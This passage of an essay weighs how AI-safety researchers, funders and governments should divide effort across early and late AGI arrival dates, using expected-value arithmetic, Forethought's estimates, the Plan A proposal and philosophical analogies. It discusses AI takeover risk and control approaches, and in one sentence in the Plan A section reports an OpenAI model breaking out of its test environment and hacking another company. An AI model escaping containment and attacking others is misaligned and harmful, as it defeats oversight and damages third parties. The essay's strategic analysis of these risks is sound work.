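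The slow plan also differs from the opening example in whom it helps. In that example, the same people lived or died in both scenarios. Here, someone who is 70 today will almost certainly die before year 40, so the slow plan does nothing for them, while work on an early AGI might save their life. A child of ten will be 50 in year 40 and has a great deal to gain, and many of the others a rescue would save are not yet born. So Benson-Tilsen can't defend his plan by saying that it gives everyone better odds. A critic who says that it neglects people alive today has a better case against this plan than against P, at least on behalf of the old.

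That would be a serious complaint if everyone moved to the slow plan. It is much weaker against the few people Benson-Tilsen is trying to recruit, some of whom couldn't do much for the 70-year-old anyway. As another commenter notes, many talented geneticists are unlikely to have the mindset AI safety requires. For such a geneticist, x may be close to zero, and a plan worth a tenth of a point is then much better than the alternative. An AI safety researcher who sees a way to gain even half a point against an early AGI should continue that work.

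## Dividing effort among early, middle and late arrival of AGI

The geneticist and the AI safety researcher can agree about when AGI will arrive and still be right to follow different plans, because each can achieve much more if AGI arrives at one time than at another, and that time is different for each. Forethought applies this reasoning to everyone who works on AI risk, focusing on how much leverage a person would have if AGI arrived on a given date rather than on how likely that date is.

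The note compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development. If that happens by the end of 2027, one of the leading American companies will probably get there first, in a world much like today's. By 2035 China could be ahead, but governments and businesses would have had years to get used to AI. By 2045 the United States and China would be about equally likely to lead, and AI would probably improve more slowly after research was automated than in the two earlier cases.

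### Preventing a takeover and improving what follows

Forethought distinguishes two ways to help. Someone can lower the risk of a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Or they can make the future better if no takeover happens, for instance by making it harder for a small group to use AI in a coup. Each kind of impact is a product:

- takeover impact = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future without a takeover
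- trajectory impact = increase in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

Suppose there is a 70% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and the future would then be worth 20% of the best possible one. Lowering the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point adds 0.2 points of expected value, while making the future 1 point better adds 0.7. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is only 10%, making the future 1 point better adds just 0.1, so lowering the risk is worth more. Trajectory work, which aims to make the future better if there is no takeover, depends on an optimistic scenario, as plan P does. A pessimist therefore has less reason to do it, though the choice also depends on how many points a person could gain from each kind of work.

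People who want to concentrate on an early arrival often argue that they could reduce risk more in that scenario. Forethought replies that they should also consider how good the future they save would be. It estimates that the future saved in the 2035 scenario would be worth 30 to 50% more than in the 2027 scenario and 55 to 90% more than in the 2045 scenario. At the 50% figure, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have more leverage there.

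Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote the note, each estimated four probabilities for each date and multiplied them to get these figures. Each probability is conditional on there being no takeover and on the things listed above it having gone well.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
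| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Putting good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Resulting value of the future** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Power is extremely concentrated if fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Values are good enough if they would lead people to a near-best future after sufficient reflection. The fourth row covers failures such as committing to a set of values too early or being unable to make deals with people who want something else.

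On Taylor's figures, the 2035 future is 1.29 times as valuable as the 2027 one (0.27/0.21) and 1.93 times as valuable as the 2045 one. On MacAskill's figures, the ratios are 1.54 and 1.58. (The four factors Taylor lists for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would reduce her 1.93 to about 1.75.) MacAskill's estimates are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he thinks good enough values are rare, but the comparison between dates depends only on the ratios.

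Forethought says the future is less valuable on the shortest timeline mainly because of the risk of extreme concentration of power. Yet the first row improves by only 5 to 8% between 2027 and 2035. Most of the difference comes from the third and fourth rows, where the evidence is weakest. Taylor calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about the fourth row. Both say that on a different day they could easily have found the future most valuable on the shortest timeline.

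A threshold of 1.5 is therefore too fragile to be the only basis for choosing a career. It matters only to people who could reduce the risk by similar amounts in both scenarios. Someone who could cut the risk by 3 points in the 2027 scenario and 1 point in the 2035 scenario has more leverage in 2027 whichever of these estimates is right.

### When probability reverses the ranking

Having the most leverage in a scenario isn't enough reason to plan for it. Suppose a researcher could remove the amounts of risk shown below and values the three futures roughly as Forethought does.

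| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk of takeover | 3 points | 1.5 points | 1 point |
| Value of the future (2027 = 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Leverage | 3 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Expected effect | 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.24 |

The researcher would have the most leverage if AGI arrived in 2027, but should plan for it to arrive in 2035. The 2027 scenario would take priority only if it were at least 70% as likely as the 2035 one.

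Real forecasts differ enough to change which scenario a researcher should plan for. In his comment on *Broad timelines*, Greenblatt puts the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Ord gives transformative AI only a 20% chance within five years, and his median date is 2038. If the researcher's leverage is 3 when the change comes within five years and 2.1 when it comes later, then on Greenblatt's forecast planning for early arrival is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and planning for late arrival is worth 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05. On Ord's forecast, the figures are 0.6 and 1.68. The two choices are equally good when the chance of early arrival is 41%, which falls between the two forecasts. Ord's milestone is more demanding than Greenblatt's, which explains part of the gap. AI progress during the rest of 2026 has made early arrival look more likely than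 it did when they wrote.

### Reasons to aim early or late

Ord weighed these considerations in 2014, when AGI seemed much further away. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance by 2040. He argued that work on specific dangers was usually better left until later, because planners can't see a distant problem clearly and may work on the wrong danger or try the wrong solution. He thought it plausible that specific research was then worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while the same effort spent on recruiting people or correcting the field's direction could be worth ten times as much.

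In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave a reason to start direct work sooner. If AI came soon, only the people already working on safety could prepare for it. Nobody knew how difficult the problem was, even to within a factor of ten, so each doubling of total effort could be expected to add about the same chance of success. This leads to the 1/n rule used earlier for crowded fields.

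Cotton-Barratt compared the value of work on the two problems by multiplying three ratios:

value of "soon" work / value of "later" work = (probability of soon / probability of later) × (relevance of present work to soon / relevance to later) × (total work on later / total work on soon)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. They thought an early arrival was about a fifth as likely as a late one, but expected the late problem to receive ten times as much work. Multiplying the ratios gives 3.3, so direct work on an early arrival was about three times as valuable as direct work on a late one. For work that mainly makes the field grow, a second model gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the late problem. Both results are uncertain. In the first model, estimates of the third ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4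 lowers the result to 0.46.

Cotton-Barratt used "soon" to mean by about 2035, which covers Forethought's first two dates. If people in 2015 had followed the advice to plan only for the more likely scenario, they would have neglected the years in which many forecasters now expect AGI.

In 2020, when his own timelines were getting shorter, Kokotajlo asked what besides probability should influence which arrival date to plan for. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* collects the main reasons to focus on early or later arrival. Early arrival is more neglected, because fewer people will have had the chance to work on it, and more predictable, because the technology and the people in charge will probably resemble today's. The reasons to focus on later arrival are that many people in AI safety are at the start of their careers and will have more influence later, that some plans need many steps in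 sequence, and that a later American administration might be more willing to regulate AI than the current one.

Some of these considerations partly offset each other. If a student will have ten times as much influence in 15 years, but the field will also be ten times as large, the 1/n rule implies that their work will make about the same difference then as now. Focusing on late arrival is more attractive for someone whose influence will grow faster than the field.

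Delaney also mentions "firefighting". If the overall chance of disaster is low, most of that chance may come from unusually early arrivals. Suppose disaster has a 30% chance in the earliest fifth of cases and a 5% chance in the rest. The early cases then contribute 6 of the 10 percentage points of total risk. Like the objection that effort should follow harm, this argument doesn't show that anything will work. Someone who thinks disaster very likely may instead favor putting effort into late arrivals, because success may be possible only if AGI comes late.

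Delaney thinks the reasons for focusing on early arrival are slightly stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which AGI has a 30% chance of arriving. This is a convenient way to express a moderate tilt toward early dates, but Delaney adds that in theory people should weigh their impact across all possible dates.

### Work that cannot wait

The most practical argument for focusing on an early arrival of AGI is that it keeps options open. If AGI turns out to be late, people can switch to plans for a late arrival, but if it comes early, they have no second chance. They should therefore do the work for an early arrival now and the rest later, if there is still time.

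An example shows why this is attractive. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late, and people can do 1,000 years of work before an early arrival and another 9,000 before a late one. Suppose also that a year of work is equally useful for either scenario, except that its value is inversely proportional to the total work done on that scenario. If everyone now works on the early arrival, the last year of their work is worth 0.2/1,000. Moving that year to the late arrival, which will get 9,000 years of work anyway, would make it worth only 0.8/9,000, less than half as much. Everyone should therefore work on the early arrival now, even though it is a quarter as likely as the late one.

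But this assumes that future workers can do everything present workers could have done. Suppose the early arrival would come in year 5 and the late one in year 20, and preparing for the late one requires a 20-year project whose first stage has to happen in the next five years. The 9,000 years of future work can't replace that stage, so both scenarios compete for the 1,000 years of work available now. The best division is then 200 years of work for the early arrival and 800 for the first stage of the slow project, since another year of work is worth the same on either (0.2/200 = 0.8/800). Under the 1/n rule, effort should be divided in proportion to probability when nobody can do the work later.

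Delaney describes the value of keeping options open but makes an exception for such plans, giving community building as an example. In a 2014 essay, Ord compares this kind of work to building a skyscraper. Builders have to finish the structure of one storey before starting the next, so hiring more of them helps only up to a point. Research can have the same limit when each question depends on the answer to the last.

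Some ideas may also take time to find. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) includes an example from arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers, but each needed to see that the other had really destroyed them. Somebody eventually suggested sawing the bombers in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people come up with such ideas after working on a problem for quite a long time. If a government started thinking about how to verify an AI treaty only when it needed one, it might not find a comparable method in time.

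In *Broad timelines*, Ord adds examples from his own career. Ten years ago, he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found that now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. Both projects had time to produce results, but they are successes chosen in hindsight, so we can't infer from them how many slow projects will have enough time from now on.

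How much work has to start early is uncertain. Ord was least sure about this of all the considerations in his 2014 essay, and the only business examples he knew of covered a couple of years. Starting early also means choosing with less knowledge. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of finishing in time if it begins now and 40% if it begins in five years. It should still wait if what people learn in those five years would make it more than 1.5 times as useful. Ord suggests that general-purpose resources, such as political influence and committed supporters, suffer least from this problem because people can decide later how to use them.

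Work that assumes AGI will arrive early can also do damage if it arrives late. In *Broad timelines*, Ord gives the example of American controls on chip exports. The White House considered the risk that they would push China to develop its own chip industry but was focused on shorter timelines. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build that industry. Ord also worries that if nothing transformative happens for many years, people may dismiss those who gave urgent warnings. Greenblatt expects this kind of harm to be small in most areas. It is probably small for research on how to monitor AI systems, but a law or a public prediction is harder to take back.

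Ord recommends that governments hedge by doing more about an early arrival than its probability alone would justify. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early arrival. One reader of his essay disagrees, seeing many people research problems other than alignment on the assumption that there is plenty of time, and almost no reports on how to solve those problems if AGI came soon. Both could be right about different parts of the field, and Ord admits it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

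### Different dates for different people

A community can prepare for several arrival dates without each person preparing for all of them. Cotton-Barratt suggests separate efforts for early and late arrivals instead of one strategy for both. Delaney thinks people at the leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all make the same forecast.

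Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of coming early. An engineer at an AI company could gain 3 points by preparing for an early arrival or 1 point by preparing for a late one. A student could gain 0.1 points by preparing for an early arrival or 2 points by preparing for a late one.

| | Preparing for early arrival | Preparing for late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Student | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |

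If the student and the engineer specialise, they gain 2.4 points in expectation. If each divides their time equally, they gain 1.52, and if both work on early arrival, they gain 1.24. The student would add almost nothing by leaving university to join the engineer.

This answers one form of the "this world" objection. A student who prepares for AGI in 2040 isn't choosing to let everyone die in 2028, because other people are better placed to prevent that and the student can support them without doing the same work. The critic's case is stronger if there are no such people. Whether it is reasonable to plan for a late arrival therefore depends partly on how many people already work on an early one, and the student should check this rather than assume that others are doing the work.

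Forethought finds a similar division between researchers and funders. Experienced researchers who can start immediately probably have the most influence if AGI arrives soon, because there would be too little time to train others. Money is harder to use quickly, because nobody can build enough good organisations in a year or two to absorb tens of billions of dollars. On medium timelines, funders could expand projects gradually and might eventually pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research under human control. Forethought therefore suggests that funders focus on AGI arriving closer to 2035. It tentatively suggests 2045 for people who work on the trajectory of the future, since humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare.

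That last recommendation is less secure than the other two. Forethought is unsure whether improving the future will be easier or harder on longer timelines. People would understand the problems better, but those in AI safety now have influence through close ties to the leading companies, and they could lose it if a government or a Chinese company took the lead. If someone could improve the future by 2 points in the 2027 scenario but only 1 point in the 2045 scenario, a 90% chance of avoiding takeover in 2045 would make up for the difference only if the chance in 2027 were below 45%.

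### Measures that could work on any date

Institutions can also look for measures that don't depend much on when AGI arrives. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider it plausible that by 2030 an AI will match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, one that the company could put in place quickly whenever it became necessary. It relies on measures that fit the way companies build AI today, such as using AI to help people judge the work of other AI systems, monitoring what models do and restricting what they can access.

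This choice leaves out foundational research that could take many years, although Shah and colleagues think it might make AI safer than the quicker methods can. They don't claim that nobody should do it. A company that may build AGI within a few years has a special duty to have something ready, while a university department could reasonably start on the slower research.

An approach that is ready at any time can still fail if AGI comes late. If progress under current methods stalls, Shah and colleagues expect much of their research to lose relevance, but the danger would also decrease. If a different kind of AI replaces today's, many of their plans would no longer suit it and they would have to rethink their approach. Such a change is more likely if AGI arrives late than if it arrives early, so this approach is most reliable on shorter timelines.

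*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), advises governments to ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of when AGI will arrive. Its first priority is investments that would be useful in every scenario, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. It contrasts these with policies that make sense only on certain timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it isn't.

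Sarma and colleagues argue that preparing too early can do real harm. Money spent on a speculative danger can't go to present problems, and badly designed rules may protect large companies from competitors or discourage useful research. These harms are hard to see, so planners may underestimate them. If any small chance of catastrophe justified a precaution, there would be no limit to what governments should spend.

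But investments of this kind don't quite work in every scenario. Expert teams and international forums take years to build, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their proposed preparations may not be ready if AGI comes by 2029, so they recommend starting at once and favouring measures that governments can carry out quickly. A well-staffed government institute could study a new kind of AI in 2040, but it may not exist in time to deal with the current kind in 2028. Their proposals are weakest if AGI arrives early, which is when the anytime approach is most useful. The two approaches therefore complement each other, and this is a better reason to pursue both than the hope that either one will work whenever AGI arrives.

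A reader of Delaney's post suggests making a grid with specific projects as rows, arrival dates as columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. The reader thinks a project that scores highly for every date would be an unusually good choice for someone very uncertain about dates. That is true, but it may not hold for a project whose scores are equally modest for every date. Q in the opening example is such a project, and P beats it.

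Uncertainty about the probabilities doesn't automatically favour Q either. Suppose the planner can't tell whether the optimistic scenario has a 2% or a 20% chance and considers both equally credible. The average is 11%, so P is worth 0.11 × 30 = 3.3 points, still more than Q's 2. A planner who distrusts every estimate may still prefer Q, but they should recognise that, on that average, they give up 1.3 expected points.

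Many of the investments that Sarma and colleagues recommend also help planners discover which scenario they are in while they can still change their plans, as the search for the miners does. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider, such as an AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. If METR's trend continues, the best public models will complete tasks of 80 working hours about half the time by mid-2027.

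Governments would then have to act on what they learned. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has already passed several milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and none of them caused a dramatic change in policy. They warn against automatic responses, since officials can't foresee the circumstances in which a milestone will arrive. Still, testing AI systems is useless to a government if no result would change what it does. A government that wants to keep its options open should at least decide which slow projects it would drop, and which emergency measures it would adopt, if AGI turned out to be two years away.

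## A plan that needs governments to cooperate

Going to gate B doesn't make it more likely that the rescuers will find the miners behind it rather than somewhere else in the mine. Political plans can work differently, because people who argue for a treaty may make governments more willing to sign it. The probability of the optimistic scenario then depends partly on what the planner does. One example is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for delaying superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything). Kokotajlo, who leads the group, earlier co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which the race to build such systems ends in disaster.

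### What Plan A asks for

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal. The United States and China would regulate advanced AI together, so that neither had to cut corners on safety for fear that the other would race ahead.

The American and Chinese governments would control the supply of new AI chips and move existing ones to data centres that both sides could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that they could track down 98.5% of the chips. Each government would regulate its own companies and stop them from letting AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, though not the models themselves, and customers' conversations would stay private. Competitors in other countries could then catch up, which would make a monopoly less likely. New data centres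 would have to be easy to destroy if the deal collapsed. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's data centres, or the Americans could build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese theirs in Canada.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview from 80,000 Hours, reports that Kokotajlo and his colleagues see a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%. He thinks a major deal with China is unlikely, and that full research transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan. By early August, his interviewer at Lawfare noted, he had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%, after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company.

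### "America would never do it"

Critics object that this is a plan for a politically optimistic world, because it simply assumes that the American government will follow its advice. One reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, finds that premise so far-fetched that smaller problems don't matter. Another says that only Nixon could have opened relations with China, and asks which president could put this deal together within three or four years. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* includes a more specific objection from two commentators, who expect China to reject any deal that keeps it behind and the United States to reject any deal that doesn't. If they are right, there may be no deal that both countries would sign.

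Kokotajlo told Axios, in its *First look* (2026), that it is still "good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. Mowshowitz doesn't endorse Plan A, but thinks it deserves serious work. When people say that America or China would never do it, he replies "Not with that attitude", and adds that if they are right, they should get to work on an alternative. He also points out that Covid quickly made lockdowns and trillions of dollars in cash payments possible.

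Several AI safety researchers support Plan A without expecting it to happen. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely but worth pushing for, partly because a badly executed version would still help. Marius Hobbhahn at first thought the plan was unrealistic because too many improbable things had to go right. He then decided that the problem itself was very hard and that this was the best plan available. Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that trying it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut down AI development.

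Another critic, the writer Ramez Naam, thinks the threat is made up and that Plan A's controls would likely lead to authoritarianism. Mowshowitz thinks the threat is real but accepts that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050. Unlike plan P, Plan A could do real harm in a scenario without danger.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doesn't know which of these worlds he is in. He suggests that believers and sceptics agree in advance on events that would make everyone more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. One sceptic among Alexander's readers has promised to support some international agreement if AI pushes annual economic growth above 10% or puts more than 20% of people out of work. Such promises would make cooperation more likely in the scenarios that need it, without imposing its burdens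 in those that don't. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that people would keep their promises, since AI developers have crossed earlier red lines with little hesitation.

### How much an argument has to achieve

The expected effect of campaigning for a deal between governments is the change the campaign makes to the probability of a deal, multiplied by how much a deal would help. Critics who cite the low odds of a deal are therefore using the wrong number. If governments had a 50% chance of making the deal whether or not anyone campaigned, there would be no reason to campaign. But if they had a 5% chance with a campaign and none without it, all 5 percentage points would be due to the campaign.

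Kokotajlo thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues. Suppose humanity has a 45% chance of survival without a deal and an 85% chance with one. A campaign that raises the probability of a deal from 15% to 20% then adds 0.05 × 40 = 2 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, even though there will probably still be no deal. If the same people instead worked on a fallback plan that adds 2 points only if there is no deal, they would raise the overall chance by 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points. The campaign is better than the fallback plan if it raises the probability of a deal by more than 4.25 points.

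One advocate will achieve far less than that, but one person working on the fallback will also add far less than 2 points. With these numbers, raising the chance of a deal by one point does as much good as raising the chance of survival without a deal by about half a point.

There is little evidence about how far a campaign can move governments. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, but Kokotajlo raised his estimate because of a hacking incident. A campaign could also backfire. Richard Ngo, who commented on Plan A before its release, thinks the plan's talk of a race with China reinforces a harmful idea, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right.

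The campaign may also run out of time. In the published scenario the deal begins in 2029, but Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If a deal after that point would be too late, the campaign's 2 points fall to 1, and a fallback that was ready sooner would be better.

Even if there is enough time to reach a deal, a campaign for one can do harm if it delays work on the fallback. Suppose that work would raise the chance of survival without a deal by 5 percentage points if it started now, but by only 2 if it started after a campaign had failed.

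| | Chance of a deal | Survival without a deal | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15% | 45% | 51.0% |
| Campaign first, fallback later | 20% | 47% | 54.6% |
| Fallback now, no campaign | 15% | 50% | 55.3% |
| Both now | 20% | 50% | 57.0% |

Campaigning first makes a deal more likely but leaves people with a lower chance of survival than never campaigning. It would raise their chance only if the delay reduced the fallback's 5 points by less than about 2.2. But if different people can campaign and work on the fallback at the same time, the campaign is clearly worth adding.

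*Additional research for Plan A* also supports working on several things at once. It asks for detailed scenarios of plans that would be less desirable but easier to carry out. In a reply to a reader of the post, one author says the plan probably won't happen, but wants to pitch it to both the Trump administration and its successors.

Some fallbacks make a deal less likely. The AI Futures Project describes three courses the United States could take without a deal. It could race at full speed, spend its lead of about six months on safety, or spend the lead on safety while also holding China back, by sabotage if necessary. Suppose that preparing for sabotage raises the chance of survival without a deal by 2 percentage points but lowers the probability of a deal from 15% to 10%. The overall chance of survival then falls from 51% to 50.8%.

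Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States seriously regulating its own companies before approaching China. He thinks Chinese officials would be more likely to believe an American government that had already made real sacrifices, and the regulation would bring some benefits even if they refused a deal. It would also reduce the US lead a little.

### Having a plan ready for a crisis

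Work on a plan can be useful even if it persuades nobody at the time. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what comes next. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that people should put most of their energy into preparing for unlikely scenarios in which political will suddenly appears. But this reader doubts that Plan A is the right preparation, because researchers could still publish the idea for an AI efficient enough not to need a giant data centre.

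Preparation would make a deal cheaper as well as safer. Kokotajlo says that if the two governments agreed today, inspectors could verify that the chips were switched off, but even a crash programme to build suitable new data centres would take 6 to 18 months. If monitoring devices and conversion kits were ready, existing data centres could keep serving customers in the meantime. He estimates that developing and making the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

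If a deal has a 15% chance of happening, and such preparation raises the chance of survival under a deal from 75% to 85%, then it adds 1.5 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, even if it doesn't make a deal more likely. This is a strong reason to recommend a good plan to an audience that isn't listening yet, but a better reason to build the devices and work out the details than to repeat the recommendation.

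### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have long argued about plans that depend on someone's doubtful future conduct. *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, describes Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and able to do it, so it would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. That would be worse than declining, which would let the editor find someone else.

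Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that whether the professor ought to accept the book review depends on what he would in fact do afterwards. Since he would not write it, they conclude that he ought to decline. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because the best course of action open to him is to accept and then write the review. They object that actualists let him use his own laziness as an excuse. Actualists can answer that if he accepts, as possibilists advise, nobody will review the book. Jackson and Pargetter agree that he ought to accept and write, but deny that he therefore ought to accept.

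The case is a good analogy for a government that could sign the deal and later break it. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* observes that in the plan's imagined failures, the monitoring works but the people responsible explain the warnings away. In one of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, the players agreed to a cruder slowdown that only limited computing power, and they made little progress on alignment over several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

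Breaking the deal could be worse than never signing it. Kokotajlo estimates that a new race would go about ten times as fast if the world had 100 times as much computing power when the deal was broken. Actualists will say that the United States ought not to sign if we treat it as a single agent that is certain to break the deal and cause this worse outcome.

The proposal to make new data centres easy to destroy is a response to this problem. Suppose the professor's review would be worth 10, a substitute's review 6 and no review 0. He should then accept only if he is more than 60% likely to write it. But if the editor keeps the substitute on standby, the worst result of accepting is also worth 6, so any chance that he will write is reason enough to accept. Kokotajlo likewise thinks that if the deal broke down and the two sides destroyed the new data centres, they would be no worse off than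 if they had never made the deal. They might be better off, because alignment research would have advanced. This depends on whether they can destroy the data centres without starting a war.

The analogy fails for people who campaign for Plan A, because the professor is able to write the review, but an advocate can't sign a treaty for two governments. Possibilists say people should choose the best course open to them, and an advocate's options don't include other people's choices. Possibilists therefore agree with actualists that an advocate should forecast how governments will respond and use that forecast to compare the campaign with the fallback. Possibilism doesn't justify ignoring the low odds just because governments *could* cooperate.

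Possibilism matters more for the governments themselves. A president who says that America would never make the deal is partly deciding that it won't, whereas an analyst who says so is only forecasting. If American leaders could make the deal but don't want to, a possibilist will say that their reluctance doesn't weaken their duty. On this view, Kokotajlo can be right about what they ought to do even if none of them listens.

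No president can make China sign a deal or force a successor to keep it, so a president has to forecast what other people will do. Regulating American companies depends on the cooperation of fewer people. A government that expects China to refuse still has to decide whether rules at home are worth losing part of its lead.

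## When planners assume what their plan needs

In every case so far, the planners have kept their original estimate of how likely the optimistic scenario is. The rescuers at gate B still think the miners are probably behind gate A, and Kokotajlo recommends Plan A without expecting governments to adopt it. Many people would find it hard to keep their estimates fixed in this way. Someone who starts with "my plan works only if the danger comes late" may come to believe that the danger will probably come late, without having learned anything new. Critics who fear this can accept the whole calculation in favour of plan P and still distrust the people who rely on it.

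Suppose a planner chose P when the evidence gave the optimistic scenario a 20% chance, and now believes the chance is 70%, although the evidence hasn't changed. The mistake does no harm as long as P is the best plan available. But suppose somebody proposes plan R, which adds 10 points in the more likely scenario and nothing in the optimistic one. At 20%, R is worth 8 points and P only 6, so the planner should switch. At 70%, R seems to be worth 3 points and P 21, so the planner will turn down the better plan.

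### Comfortable improbabilities

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, warned about this in a 2022 essay usually called "Death with Dignity". He said that humanity would almost certainly fail to make AGI safe, and that people should aim to die with more dignity, by which he meant improving humanity's odds of survival, however poor they remained. He published the essay on 1 April, but his colleague Rob Bensinger explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and the final answer were jokes.

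An imaginary questioner in the essay has a clever scheme that will almost certainly fail. He asks whether he should act as if it will work, since everyone is doomed otherwise. Yudkowsky says no, because that means leaving reality for a more comfortable place. The questioner then makes the argument for P, that all the expected value lies in the scenarios where the scheme works, and Yudkowsky gives several answers.

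He says that people who do this make another convenient but improbable assumption each time they meet an unpleasant fact, and don't keep count. He also thinks that schemes in an unfamiliar field that look fairly promising have almost no chance in practice, and that their inventors tend to do harm because they have stopped listening to objections.

His other answer is that humanity, if it survives, will probably do so because something went unexpectedly well and people who had kept an accurate picture of their situation were able to use it. The particular piece of luck a planner hopes for is much less likely than some piece of luck or other. Suppose ten surprises could each make survival possible, each has a 2% chance, and no two can happen together, so the chance that one of them happens is 20%. A plan that adds 30 points if one particular surprise happens adds 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points on average.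 General preparation, such as training a capable research team, might add only 5 points, but it would do so whichever surprise happened, so it adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 point on average.

This is a good argument against betting on one surprise out of many, but it is weaker when one scenario is much more likely than the others. If one of the surprises had a 20% chance, a plan built around it would be worth 6 points, the same as P. Forecasters such as Ord give a large share of the probability to AGI arriving late, so a late arrival isn't the kind of miracle Yudkowsky had in mind.

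Bensinger's summary of the essay allows for P. On his reading, a good strategy starts from the most accurate picture of the world possible. It should preferably work in many scenarios, and failing that, it should need only one miracle, and an unusually likely one. A planner with a bad strategy starts from the thought that everyone is doomed if things are as they appear, and takes this as permission to believe something nicer. They casually adopt several hopeful assumptions that they would never have bet on. P needs one assumption, and the planner can honestly say it has a 20% chance of being true.

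### One assumption or three

Yudkowsky had written about this habit before, in MIRI's 2017 *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. It is a dialogue between Amber, who wants a company to make its trading drones secure, and Coral, a security expert who thinks the project is hopeless. Amber suggests that she should assume everything Coral has told her is false, since she can win only if it is. When Coral asks whether she says that often, Amber replies that she does whenever victory seems unlikely enough. Coral could perhaps accept someone doing this once in a lifetime, but considers doing it more than once "sheer madness".

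The opening example supports her view. Suppose P adds 30 points only if several independent assumptions all hold, and each has a 20% chance of holding.

| Number of assumptions | Chance that all of them hold | Expected effect of P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6 points |
| 2 | 4% | 1.2 points |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.24 points |

Plan Q is worth 2 points, so P is still worth choosing with one such assumption but not with two. A planner who has come to regard each of the three as 70% likely will estimate a 34% chance that all of them hold, which is 43 times too high.

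But the assumptions may support one another. A government that agrees to slow AI down is probably also more willing to pay for safety research. If the first assumption has a 20% chance, the second a 60% chance given the first, and the third an 80% chance given both, the chance that all three hold is 9.6%. P is then worth 2.9 points, still more than Q. So a planner should ask how likely each further assumption is if the earlier ones are true. Planners can easily overestimate this likelihood, because someone already imagining a world in which two things have gone well will find a third natural.

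### Playing to outs

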